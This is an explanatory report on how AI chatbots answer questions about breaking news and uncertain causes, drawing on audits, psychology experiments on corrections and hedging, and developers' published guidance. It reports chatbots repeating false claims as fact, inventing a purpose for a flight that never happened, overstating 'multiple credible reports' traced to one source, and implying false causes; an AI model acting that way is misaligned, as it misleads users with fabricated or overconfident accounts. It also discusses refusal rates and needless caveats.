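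Suppose an assistant gives a substation fire a 20% chance of having caused a blackout. It then finds a news report that blames a fire. Suppose also that such a report is three times likelier to appear if a fire really was the cause than if it wasn't. The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

- The starting odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25.
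- The report multiplies them by 3, giving 0.75.
- Odds of 0.75 are a probability of 0.75 / 1.75, or about 43%.

After one report, then, the fire is still more likely than not to be the wrong explanation. Each further independent report would multiply the odds by 3 again:

| Independent reports | Probability that a fire was the cause |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 87% |
| 4 | 95% |
| 5 | 98% |

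Now suppose the assistant finds five reports, but four of them copied the first. The copies would have appeared whether or not the first report was right, so they add no evidence, and the probability is still 43%. An assistant that counts them as independent will reach 98% and present the fire as practically certain. If it does this with a hundred such stories, about 57 of them will be wrong. If one of the four later outlets had its own source at the substation, the probability would be 69%.

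An assistant doesn't normally do this sum, but it makes the same mistake when it writes that several outlets confirm a claim without checking where they got it. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, social media users claimed that a Chinese cargo plane had switched off its transponder and secretly flown to Iran. Their evidence was a screenshot from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24 showing a plane owned by the Luxembourg airline Cargolux. The British newspaper The Telegraph and Australia's News.com.au both reported the story. Flight histories showed that none of the planes had entered Iranian airspace, and both Flightradar24 and Cargolux said so.

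*AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025), a regular NewsGuard audit, found that six of eleven chatbots repeated the claim as fact six days after it first appeared. Perplexity's automated account on X posted that "multiple credible reports" confirmed the landing, but those reports traced back to the same misread flight data. Grok's account also gave a purpose for the flight, which never took place. It wrote that the flight was probably carrying military equipment or sanctioned goods, given China's history of cooperation with Iran.

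For the same reason, asking a second assistant is a weaker check than it seems. Six chatbots agreed about the cargo plane. Suzgun and colleagues also found that chatbots from all four companies in their study often made similar wrong substitutions in Hindi, which suggests their searches share weaknesses.

### Before and after the fact-check

Since February 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact has tested how much an assistant's answer depends on somebody else having done the checking. Its reporters put a neutrally worded question about a claim to ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Gemini just before publishing an article on it, and ask again once the article is out. In the first five months, they recorded 39 major errors.

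Many of these errors involved pictures and videos. Most of the models accepted an AI-generated image of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. Asked about footage of a blaze close to Glasgow's Central Station, Grok answered that Iranian missiles had hit Tel Aviv. ChatGPT chose the same wrong city, but described a residential fire from October 2024 and named the street.

The models' answers often improved after Full Fact published its fact checks. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right afterwards, and some answers cited Full Fact's article. But two Gemini models still accepted a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission. Grok stopped accepting a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly stated that he was not the mayor.

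Google replied that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a channel meant for developers. It said that Gemini consistently debunked the same claims when Google tried them on the Gemini website. OpenAI also objected that Full Fact had not tested the ordinary ChatGPT product, and that the questions should have included the images instead of links to social media posts.

These are fair objections to treating the errors as typical of what users see. Two of the three Gemini models were from an older generation, and Full Fact counted errors without saying how many questions it had asked, so there is no error rate to compare. But Google ran its own check after Full Fact contacted it, when corrections were already online. That check shows that Gemini can find a fact-check, but not what it would have answered on the first day.

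### Putting the pages together

The EBU study is the best source on how assistants combine reports, because journalists graded whole answers. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 real audience questions. They told the assistants to use each broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Of the 2,709 answers, 31% had significant problems with sources, 20% with accuracy and 14% with missing context.

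Finland's public broadcaster, Yle, noticed that assistants often merged articles from different times into one misleading account. Each article may have been right when it was written. When asked how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, assistants gave answers with significant problems 47% of the time because searches still returned earlier tolls, even though the count was no longer changing quickly. One Copilot answer named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death.

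When an assistant gets the order of events wrong, it can imply a false cause. ChatGPT told the BBC that British police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared the man convicted of the murder. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while his appeal was still under way. ChatGPT's version makes it look as though the police acted only because the court forced them to. In another answer, Copilot implied that Elon Musk had resigned as a presidential adviser because of the argument over whether he had given a Nazi salute.

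Getting a date wrong by a single day matters in the same way. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, published in May 2026, lists wrong market dates among the typical mistakes it found in answers about finance. An assistant that dates a market fall one day late will look for its cause in the wrong day's news, and will probably find something that seems to explain it.

Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, put 3,136 prompts to four chatbots and collected 12,542 answers. It graded them with automated judges, which it had tuned until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. About 30% of the answers contained at least one factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Forum AI calls finance a particular weak spot, but of the two finance error rates it gives, Claude's 43% is only slightly above its overall rate and Grok's 37% is below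 its overall rate.

Claude had the best sources of the four, yet more than four in ten of its answers contained a mistake. This is compatible with the finding that chatbots rarely go wrong once they have the right page, because the tests required different kinds of answers. A multiple-choice question needs one fact, but explaining a news event nearly always takes a long answer, which may contain twenty. If each of those facts has an independent 98% chance of being right, about a third of such answers will contain an error.

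Suzgun and colleagues attribute 8.2% of all errors, and 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's, to cases where the model relied on its own reasoning over what it had read. In these cases the model infers what must have happened, as models also do when they supply causes in experiments. Another 1.5% of errors came from dropping an important qualifier, for example by treating a proposed law as already in force. That share is small, but explanations in early news reports depend heavily on qualifiers. An assistant that changes "likely initiated" to "caused" presents a grid operator's preliminary view as a finding.

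### Answering anyway

Assistants used to decline many more questions about the news. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025, and NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) adds figures for July. In each audit, NewsGuard asked ten or eleven leading chatbots questions based on false claims in the news and sorted the answers into three groups. The table's August figures for corrections were calculated by subtracting the other two groups from the total.

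| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Declined to answer | Corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The table gives weaker support than NewsGuard's headline suggests for the claim that the rate of false information had nearly doubled in a year. NewsGuard changes the claims it tests from one audit to the next, and the rate rose by 15 points between July and August 2025 alone, almost as much as over the whole year. It was back to just over 28% in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard ran its most recent audit in May 2026, again with eleven chatbots and ten false claims, and provides the results to readers who register.

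The decline in non-responses is much steadier, and the BBC and EBU also found it. In the BBC's first study, which used answers from December 2024, assistants refused 3% of questions. In the EBU study half a year later, they refused 17 of 3,113, or 0.5%.

Chatbots repeated more false claims in August 2025 than a year earlier, but they also corrected more. Refusals fell by 31 percentage points. If the answers chatbots already gave hadn't changed, 17 of those points became repeated false claims and 14 became corrections. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a refusal is. NewsGuard counts refusals as failures, so by its measure the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%. Someone who would rather get no answer than a false one would say the chatbots got worse.

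NewsGuard attributes the change to web search. Chatbots that had cited their knowledge cutoff could now find pages on almost any subject, including sites that propagandists had set up for chatbots to find. But according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), developers had also updated their chatbots over the same year to respond to more prompts. Both changes may have contributed. A test to separate their effects would ask the same assistant the same unanswerable questions with search on and off. Suzgun and colleagues switched search off, but only for questions that had an answer.

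A chatbot can also answer and admit that the facts are uncertain, but the EBU's journalists found that assistants did this badly. One BBC journalist wrote that Gemini had failed to reply with "a simple and accurate 'we don't know'" and tried to fill the gap with explanation. The journalist thought a good reporter would have explained the limits of what was known.

Assistants sometimes express doubt too late in an answer. In the NPR test, Meta AI answered a question about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and didn't say until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

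Links can make an answer look better supported than it is. GPT-5 cited at least one source in 97.8% of its answers to Suzgun and colleagues' questions, yet it ranked fifth of six in accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often and ranked third. Research from Washington University in St. Louis, cited by NPR, found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. Google responded that an overview may draw on several pages.

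### Why the audits disagree

Depending on which audit someone reads, chatbots get the news wrong about one time in eight or nearly half the time.

| Audit | When the chatbots answered | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | May–June 2025 | Questions from audiences | 45% had a significant problem |
| NewsGuard | August 2025 | False claims in the news | 35% repeated the claim |
| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | Published facts, multiple choice | 12% were wrong |
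| Forum AI | Months before May 2026 | Politics, economics and everyday topics | 30% had a factual error |
| NPR | July 2026 | Foreign propaganda | About 25% did not fully correct it |

The audits measure different things, so comparing their results can't show whether assistants improved. The EBU's 45% includes answers with accurate facts but bad links. Forum AI's best-known figure, that 90% of answers about US elections failed, combines errors with political bias and poor choice of sources. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of those answers contained a factual error. The best evidence of progress comes from the BBC, which used much the same method twice and found significant problems in 51% of answers in December 2024 and 37% about six months later.

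The audits also differ on which assistant is best. In NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, Claude repeated the fewest false claims, at 10%, while ChatGPT repeated 40%, Euronews reported. But in Forum AI's results, Claude's answers contained errors more than four times as often as ChatGPT's. NewsGuard may ask each chatbot only a few dozen questions in an audit. In June 2025 it asked 30, so three answers changed a chatbot's score by ten percentage points. Companies also replace their models every few months. The NPR test is the most recent of the five, and developers have released newer models since July.

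All five organisations wrote or chose questions that somebody could already answer, although some of the EBU's came close to testing how assistants explain events. "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" was among its worst questions, with significant problems other than sourcing in 46% of answers. The figure was only 16% for each of three other why-questions, which were among the best: why the astronauts had been stuck in space, why Volodymyr Zelensky doesn't wear suits, and why Donald Trump wants to buy Greenland. Each question received about 90 answers, so the gap is too large to dismiss as chance.

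The EBU found that assistants struggled with stories that changed quickly or involved many actors, and did better where the explanation had been stable for months. So asking "why" doesn't seem to be what makes a question hard. An hour after a blackout, there is no stable explanation yet, and no public audit has measured how often assistants invent an explanation that early.

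## What do early explanations and admitted uncertainty do to readers?

An invented explanation can do lasting harm because readers often keep relying on it after it has been corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. But readers may also lose faith in a source that admits it doesn't know. Researchers have measured how such answers affect people's beliefs, trust in the source and behaviour, and the three don't always change together.

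### The warehouse fire

In 1994, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published an experiment that many researchers have since copied. They gave American students a series of short messages about a warehouse fire and told them to read as if they had a newspaper in front of them. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It’s false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, describe what the students read:

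- Both groups learned that a short circuit in the wiring of a closet might have started the fire.
- One group then read that somebody had carelessly stored flammable materials in the closet, namely cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. A later message said that the closet had actually been empty.
- The control group read from the start that the closet was empty, and nothing about paint or gas.

The students then answered factual questions and questions that required reasoning, such as what could have caused the explosions. Both groups remembered the story about equally well, but the first group brought up the paint and gas much more often. The groups' averages differed by 1.52 standard deviations, a measure called *d*. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average student in the first group would have relied on the retracted claim more than about 94% of the control group did.

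These students had not simply missed the correction. Connor Desai and Reimers report in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* that people keep using a retracted claim even when they demonstrably remember the correction.

*Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* describes two competing accounts of why this happens. In the first, people remember both the claim and its correction, but sometimes recall only the claim when asked a question. In the second, people build a mental model of how one thing led to another in an event, and a bare retraction removes the cause and leaves a gap. Readers may then go back to the paint and gas because an account with a cause makes more sense to them than one without.

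The second account explains why a replacement cause works better than a bare retraction. Readers relied less on the paint and gas when Johnson and Seifert gave them another cause for the fire, such as arson. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) combined a plausible alternative with a detailed warning about the effect, which reduced reliance on the old claim further but did not end it.

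In the first hours after a blackout, nobody can offer a replacement explanation. On 29 April 2025, the grid operator REN denied that it had blamed the weather for the Iberian blackout, but nobody could yet say what had caused it. The full official account took almost eleven months, so for most of that time a reader who had believed the weather story had only a partial explanation to replace it.

### How much of a false cause survives

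Laurent and colleagues repeated the experiment online with two groups of 21 and 23 French speakers. For each question that required reasoning, participants divided ten points among four possible answers instead of writing their own. The result confirmed the original one and is good evidence that the effect is real. But with groups this small, the study could reliably detect only a large effect, so it is weak evidence about the effect's size.

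An earlier attempt by Connor Desai and Reimers had found that both groups mentioned the paint and gas equally often. Laurent and colleagues point to a change in what its control group read. The message said that a closet "reportedly containing cans of oil paint and gas cylinders" had been empty, so these participants first heard of the paint and gas from the denial. The correction may have worked fully in the other group, or the denial may have given the control group the idea.

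That ambiguity matters to an assistant deciding whether to mention a false rumour. Repeating the rumour in a correction seems to help people who already know it. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, readers of fictional news events relied less on a retracted cause when the correction reminded them of it. But people who have never heard the rumour may first learn of it from the denial. An assistant usually can't tell which kind of reader it has unless the question mentions the rumour.

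Averages over many studies are far smaller than Johnson and Seifert's figure. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections do not entirely remove the effect of false claims. The remaining influence was a correlation of 0.05 (a *d* of roughly 0.1), about a fifteenth of the original effect.

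An average effect across studies does not show that corrections nearly always succeed. *Meaningless Means #4* (Simmons, 2025) shows how such an average can mislead, using a different meta-analysis that put the success of debunking at a *d* of only 0.11. Suppose a false claim raises belief by 40 points and a correction lowers it by 20. One study might report the 20 points that the correction removed, and another the 20 that remained. If the first counts as positive and the second as negative, the average is zero, even though the correction removed half of the added belief.

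Simmons averaged the two kinds of result separately and got 0.48 for correction and 0.39 for persistence. He offers these averages only as evidence that both effects exist and warns readers not to cite them as estimates, because the studies differ too much to average. Chan and Albarracin (2025) have since defended their meta-analysis against other critics in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, where they confirm that it combined several types of study, including work on debunking and on continued influence.

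The false cause in the warehouse fire story may also be easier to correct than most real misinformation. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, found that corrections had a much weaker effect on real-world misinformation (a correlation of 0.14) than on claims researchers had made up (0.48). Laboratory studies leave out some of the conditions that make a false cause hard to correct. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well when the claim came from a credible source, when people had seen it several times, and when time had passed before the correction. The Iberian weather story met all three conditions, since several well-known outlets published it and REN didn't deny it until the next day.

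Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false claim. A newspaper can print a correction for the same readers, but someone who asks an assistant about a blackout may never return to that conversation, and could remain misinformed even if the assistant gives the next person the right answer.

A standing notice under a chat window that AI makes mistakes is unlikely to solve this, because it is closer to a general reminder than to a detailed warning. The 2010 study of warnings found that telling people in detail about continued influence reduced it, while a general reminder that facts aren't always checked before publication helped less.

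The effect may be less consistent for claims about people. *Did he or didn’t he?* describes three experiments in which participants read 27 statements about a man named John. One statement might accuse him of something, such as an affair, and later turn out to be false. The evidence was mixed on whether the accusation still affected their impression of him. That is slightly reassuring about wrongly named suspects, though a real suspect can lose a job or face threats before any correction appears.

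### What reasons add to a wrong answer

Assistants usually give reasoning along with a cause, and that reasoning makes a false claim more convincing. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) introduces the problem with an imagined reader of breaking news who finds little reporting on a strange headline and asks an AI assistant about it.

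In their experiment, 589 Americans rated how true each of 20 statements was, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labeled each statement true or false, sometimes wrongly, and participants could change their rating. Some participants saw only the label, while others also saw reasons for it, which the researchers had generated with GPT-3.

A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points, and adding reasons raised it by another 0.3. A wrong verdict lowered belief in true headlines by about 1.7 points, and adding reasons lowered it by another 0.7. Wrong explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. People who did well on a test of resisting hasty answers were not clearly better protected.

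GPT-3 is a very old model, but the researchers selected its better explanations, so current assistants may not be more persuasive than the ones in the test. Explanations with faulty logic convinced people less, but that offers little protection against an invented cause for a market fall. "Investors sold after weak inflation figures" is logical, and the reader can't tell from the sentence that it lacks evidence.

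Length has a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave people long and short versions of models' answers to general knowledge and exam questions. The long versions, typically 64 to 115 words, made people more confident that the answer was right but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### What a range costs, and what a vague warning costs

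Admitting uncertainty about numbers mostly does not destroy readers' trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran four online experiments with 4,249 people in total for *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first, participants read about the number of unemployed people in Britain, the number of tigers in India, or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a range, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

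The table combines the four experiments. It gives the effect of each addition in standard deviations, compared with the figure alone.

| What readers judged | Numerical range | Statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure was | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| How far they trusted the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| How far they trusted the people behind it | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Readers should trust a figure somewhat less when they learn it is uncertain, so a fall in the second row is not necessarily a failure. The third row matters more to a communicator's reputation, and the range did almost no harm there. People's views on immigration did not change how they reacted to uncertainty about migration figures, which suggests that the result isn't limited to dull subjects.

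The researchers then tested this on real news. On 15 October 2019, visitors to the BBC News website saw one of three versions of an article about a rise in unemployment to 3.9%. One version gave only the figure, one called it "estimated", and one added a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 readers who answered questions about the article, those who saw the range thought the figure was less certain, but they trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist as much as other readers did. The word "estimated" had no detectable effect, even on how certain the figure seemed.

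In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) studied a situation closer to breaking news. Between March and May 2020, as Covid-19 spread, they told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% reduced trust in the number slightly or not at all, and did not affect trust in its source. Saying only that there was "some uncertainty" could reduce both. A second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, found that a range had just as little effect on trust when the figure was a forecast.

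An assistant can give a death toll as a range, such as "between 40 and 60", but it can't do the same for a cause, because there is nothing halfway between a cyberattack and a fallen cable. It could give each possible cause a probability, but within an hour of a blackout it would seldom have grounds for the numbers. "The cause is not yet known" is therefore more like the verbal statements, which reduced trust more. It may reduce trust less than they did, because readers learn which fact is missing and that it is still to come, but neither experiment tested this.

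### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested how people respond to hedged answers from an AI system. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right half the time. In two groups, half of the system's answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but"). The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

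| | What it measures | No hedges | General hedges | First-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the system's answers (1–5) | Belief | 3.95 | 3.80 | 3.66 |
| View of the system as trustworthy (1–5) | Trust | 3.90 | 4.00 | 3.86 |
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | Trust | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 |
| Gave the same answer as the system | Behaviour | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Answered correctly | Behaviour | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |

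Only the first-person hedges had a statistically significant effect, and they affected every measure except how trustworthy people considered the system. People thought no worse of the system's honesty or ability, but they were less keen to use it. Chatbots already refuse far fewer news questions than they did in 2024, and a result like this gives their developers a commercial reason not to return to refusing more of them.

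The fourth group, who had no AI system, got 74.2% right, so hedging mainly reversed the loss of accuracy caused by an unreliable system. If the system had been right nine times out of ten, the same wariness might have made people less accurate. The results support hedging doubtful answers, but not all answers.

Small differences in wording can matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer that began with a particular phrase:

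| Opening phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely" | 84% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |

Every percentage is a multiple of four, so there were probably about 25 judgments per phrase, and the difference between the last two rows may be only one person. If an assistant says a fire "most likely" caused a blackout, readers may therefore be about as convinced as if it had said it was sure. Readers may also ignore a useful possibility because it follows "I'm not sure".

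Ideally, an explanation's wording would match the strength of the evidence. Steyvers and colleagues tested how closely it does with 301 participants and three models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o. They measured each model's confidence by the probabilities, hidden from users, that it assigned to its answers. Participants read the model's explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

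The researchers then took pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and checked how often the right one had the higher confidence. Guessing would score 50%. The models' confidence was higher for the right answer in about 75% to 78% of pairs, while the confidence of people who had read the models' normal explanations was higher for it in only 59% to 60%. The models' confidence contained useful information about their reliability that the wording of their explanations did not convey.

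Steyvers and colleagues also had the models write versions that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When they looked only at cases where the phrase matched the model's confidence, people judged more accurately whether the model was right. On the exam questions, participants also had to choose an answer, and their choices did not become more accurate. They knew better when to doubt the model but, like most people asking about a blackout, lacked the knowledge to replace its answer.

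### Medicine, trivia and unemployment figures

Newer experiments study the effect of displaying confidence, but not in breaking news. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people said that a low-confidence answer that turned out right was confusing but acceptable, while a high-confidence answer that turned out wrong seriously damaged their trust and would put them off using the system. Most preferred a percentage to a label such as "high". If people behave as they say, an assistant would lose less trust by being too cautious about the cause of an event than by being too confident.

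*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) asked people to judge AI answers to medical questions and gave them links and a search tool to check the answers. Many checked even when they saw no information about uncertainty, because they knew that AI makes mistakes. Some who did see it complained that they couldn't tell where the uncertainty values came from. The researchers suspect that the medical subject and the prominent tools encouraged checking. Neither is present when someone casually asks why the market fell.

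No published experiment appears to have shown people an assistant's answer about a real event on the day it happened, giving some a premature cause and others "not yet known", and then questioned them again after the facts came out. Nearly all the evidence above concerns questions that already had an answer or figures that officials had already estimated. An experiment on a real event as it unfolds would need to follow readers for weeks and record both what they believed and whether they looked elsewhere for a cause.

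### Rumours fill the gap

Critics of restraint can point to that missing measurement. If an assistant won't name a cause, people may get one from a less reliable source. A forged quotation blaming Russia was circulating 23 minutes after the Iberian blackout began, before any official had explained the outage. The mental-model account also supports the critics, since it implies that people dislike leaving an event unexplained.

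Kim and colleagues found some evidence that people look elsewhere when an answer is hedged. In the group that saw first-person hedges, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. Searching is usually a good outcome for a medical question because reliable pages exist. At ten past four on the day of the blackout, a search for the cause would have led to well-known outlets blaming the weather.

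Without explaining the cause, an assistant can still say when the power failed, how much generation was lost, which claims officials have denied and who is investigating. These facts help the reader judge the next rumour. It is unknown whether they satisfy people enough to stop them looking for a cause. But an assistant that offers a guess to keep out a rumour may just supply a more credible rumour, which would be harder to correct.

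### Acting before the cause is known

People sometimes have to decide what to do while experts are still arguing. Governments had to act on Covid-19 before they had good estimates of how dangerous it was. An assistant that waits for a confirmed cause before giving advice could leave someone breathing toxic smoke.

But justifying a precaution takes much weaker evidence than naming a cause. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L* if the danger is real. It is worth taking when the probability of the danger is greater than *C*/*L*. Say tap water turns brown after a flood, probably because of harmless sediment but possibly because of sewage. If drinking bottled water costs the equivalent of £1 and an illness £50, bottled water is worthwhile when the chance that the tap water would cause illness is above 2%.

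If there is a 10% chance that sewage has turned the water brown, the assistant should advise against drinking it. If it said sewage was the cause, it would be wrong nine times out of ten. It can give firm advice while admitting that the cause is uncertain. The figures for "I'm not sure, maybe" are a reason to keep the advice separate from the doubt about the cause, because a reader who sees the doubt first may discount the advice too.

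Often the cause of an event doesn't change what people need to do. Someone without power needs to save their phone's battery and keep the fridge shut, whether the grid failed because of a storm or a hacker.

### Whose account gets the benefit of the doubt

Waiting for confirmation can also favour whoever has the power to confirm. After a blackout, the grid operator holds most of the data and may be at fault. After a police shooting, the first official account comes from the force involved. An assistant sides with these organisations if it repeats their explanation but calls every other one unconfirmed.

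This objection is right about an assistant that treats official statements as facts. The head of Andalusia's government had only weak evidence for blaming a cyberattack, and the Dublin power company wrongly blamed lightning. Such errors are especially harmful because a false cause from an official is likely to be among the hardest to correct, given Walter and Tukachinsky's finding about credible sources.

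The remedy is to apply the same standard to everyone. A resident's video of a fallen line deserves as much belief as an operator's report that a crew has seen one, and an assistant can present an operator's defence of its own planning alongside its critics' claims and any data they have. Those who control the evidence will still have an advantage, which can be considerable over eleven months. No experiment described here measured whether cautious answers push readers towards the official view.

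### Hedges that say nothing

The complaint that hedging tells the reader nothing has the best experimental support of the four. Van der Bles and colleagues tested statements that a figure could be "slightly", "somewhat" or "a lot" higher or lower. Readers noticed that the figure was uncertain, but they did not reliably see it as more uncertain when the wording was stronger.

In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, however, "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" produced clearly different levels of confidence. One likely reason is that their participants saw all three phrases over 40 questions and could compare them, while van der Bles and colleagues showed each person only one. Someone who asks an assistant a single question about a blackout also has no other answers to compare, so they can't tell from "the situation is still developing" whether investigators have two good theories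 or none.

Even a regular user learns nothing from a hedge that appears in every answer. If an assistant says "the cause may be complex" about both a fallen cable that a repair crew has found and a voltage surge that nobody can explain, readers can't tell from the phrase which cause is known. An assistant that says "The operator has found two sudden losses of generation and does not know why they happened" admits just as much ignorance, but gives readers specific information that they can check against the next day's news.

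## What should the answer say?

Developers publish instructions on how their assistants should handle uncertainty, and broadcasters, health agencies and accident investigators have older rules for the first hours after an event. Together, these cover most of what a good answer needs, but they don't settle how far an assistant should go beyond confirmed facts.

### What developers tell their assistants

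OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. The version that OpenAI (2025) published in October 2025 ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

How likely an answer must be before it is worth giving depends on how much better or worse each outcome is than the next, not just on their ranking. Suppose, with invented scores, that a confident right answer is worth 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.8, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −0.5 and a confident wrong answer −2. If the model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, a hedged answer scores 0.8*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) on average, which is better than no answer when *p* is above 38%. A confident answer scores *p* − 2(1 − *p*), which is better than the hedged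 one only when *p* is above 88%.

If wrong answers do four times as much harm, as they might when the question is about a killer's motive, the two thresholds rise to about 71% and 97%. The same evidence could therefore justify a guess about a market fall but not about a shooting. Under the Spec, a model should likewise express more uncertainty when a wrong answer would do more damage.

The ranking is awkward when nobody has found the cause of an event. A model that treated "nobody knows yet" as "no answer" would rank that answer below a hedged guess that happened to be right.

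Other rules in the 2025 Spec also apply to why-questions. The facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, so someone who asks why shares fell "after the inflation figures" should get the same account of those figures as anyone else. The Spec calls refusing to discuss a polarising event "itself a form of agenda", so an assistant should not avoid the subject of the gunman altogether. In one example, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. The good answer comes from a web search and gives a date and a source, while the bad one presents a 2022 census figure as current.

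OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since. An August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises" (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*). In October 2026, the company reorganised the document around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

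In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 version of the Spec with the earlier one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The Spec also describes an aim, and OpenAI still says its models do not fully follow it, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from a German site about AI, points out.

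Developers also have to stop assistants from hedging too much. In its release notes for a March 2026 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI promises fewer "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". Reducing these together is sensible, but a model could easily lose caveats it needs, and OpenAI concedes that such problems "don't always show up in benchmarks".

In its constitution, which describes the character it wants Claude to have, Anthropic asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence and to speak plainly where the evidence is clear. Anthropic gives more specific instructions in its system prompts, the text a developer places before every conversation. Anthropic's *System Prompts* explains that these prompts include the current date, which a model needs to work out what "today" means. They apply only to Claude's own website and apps, so a company that builds a news product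 on Claude has to supply the date and any cautions itself.

One of Anthropic's published prompts covers an event after Claude's knowledge cutoff. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. The prompt gives Claude these facts, with the caveat that Claude knows them "only from this notice". Claude should confirm the suspension if asked. Because things may have changed since, it should search for newer information, or suggest Anthropic's site if it can't.

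That is a good pattern for any recent event, and it would have prevented an answer like ChatGPT's denial that US forces had captured Maduro. But someone at Anthropic had to write the notice, which won't happen in the first hour of a blackout. Claude depends on search for most news, as Anthropic explained in an update on its election safeguards. Anthropic's prompts from late 2025 also told Claude not to make overconfident claims about search results or the lack of them.

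Google withholds AI Overviews from some developing stories, but that practice doesn't settle what an answer should say when one does appear. In July 2025, xAI instructed Grok, in its published prompt, to seek out sources representing all parties on current events and to assume that viewpoints in the media are biased. That may help when a motive is disputed, but it helps less with a blackout that nobody can explain, because every party may only be guessing.

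### What other professions do

The BBC's editorial guidelines put accuracy ahead of speed in news. Under the guidelines, journalists who have conflicting early casualty estimates should report the range or choose the most authoritative source and name it. An assistant can follow the same rule without doing its own reporting.

The first principle in the crisis communication manual from the CDC, the US public health agency, is to be first, because people in a crisis tend to stay with the account they hear first. The second is to be right, and the manual says officials should also tell people what is unknown and what they are doing to find out. These principles are still compatible with the advice to wait if an assistant gives confirmed facts quickly and holds off on explaining causes. The manual also says officials should give people something useful to do, and an answer about a blackout can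 include this before anyone knows why it happened.

US air accident investigators hold briefings near the site within days of a crash. They report what they have found and measured, and decline to speculate about the cause. They can leave the cause open partly because people know a report will follow. An assistant won't publish a report, so it has to tell the reader who will.

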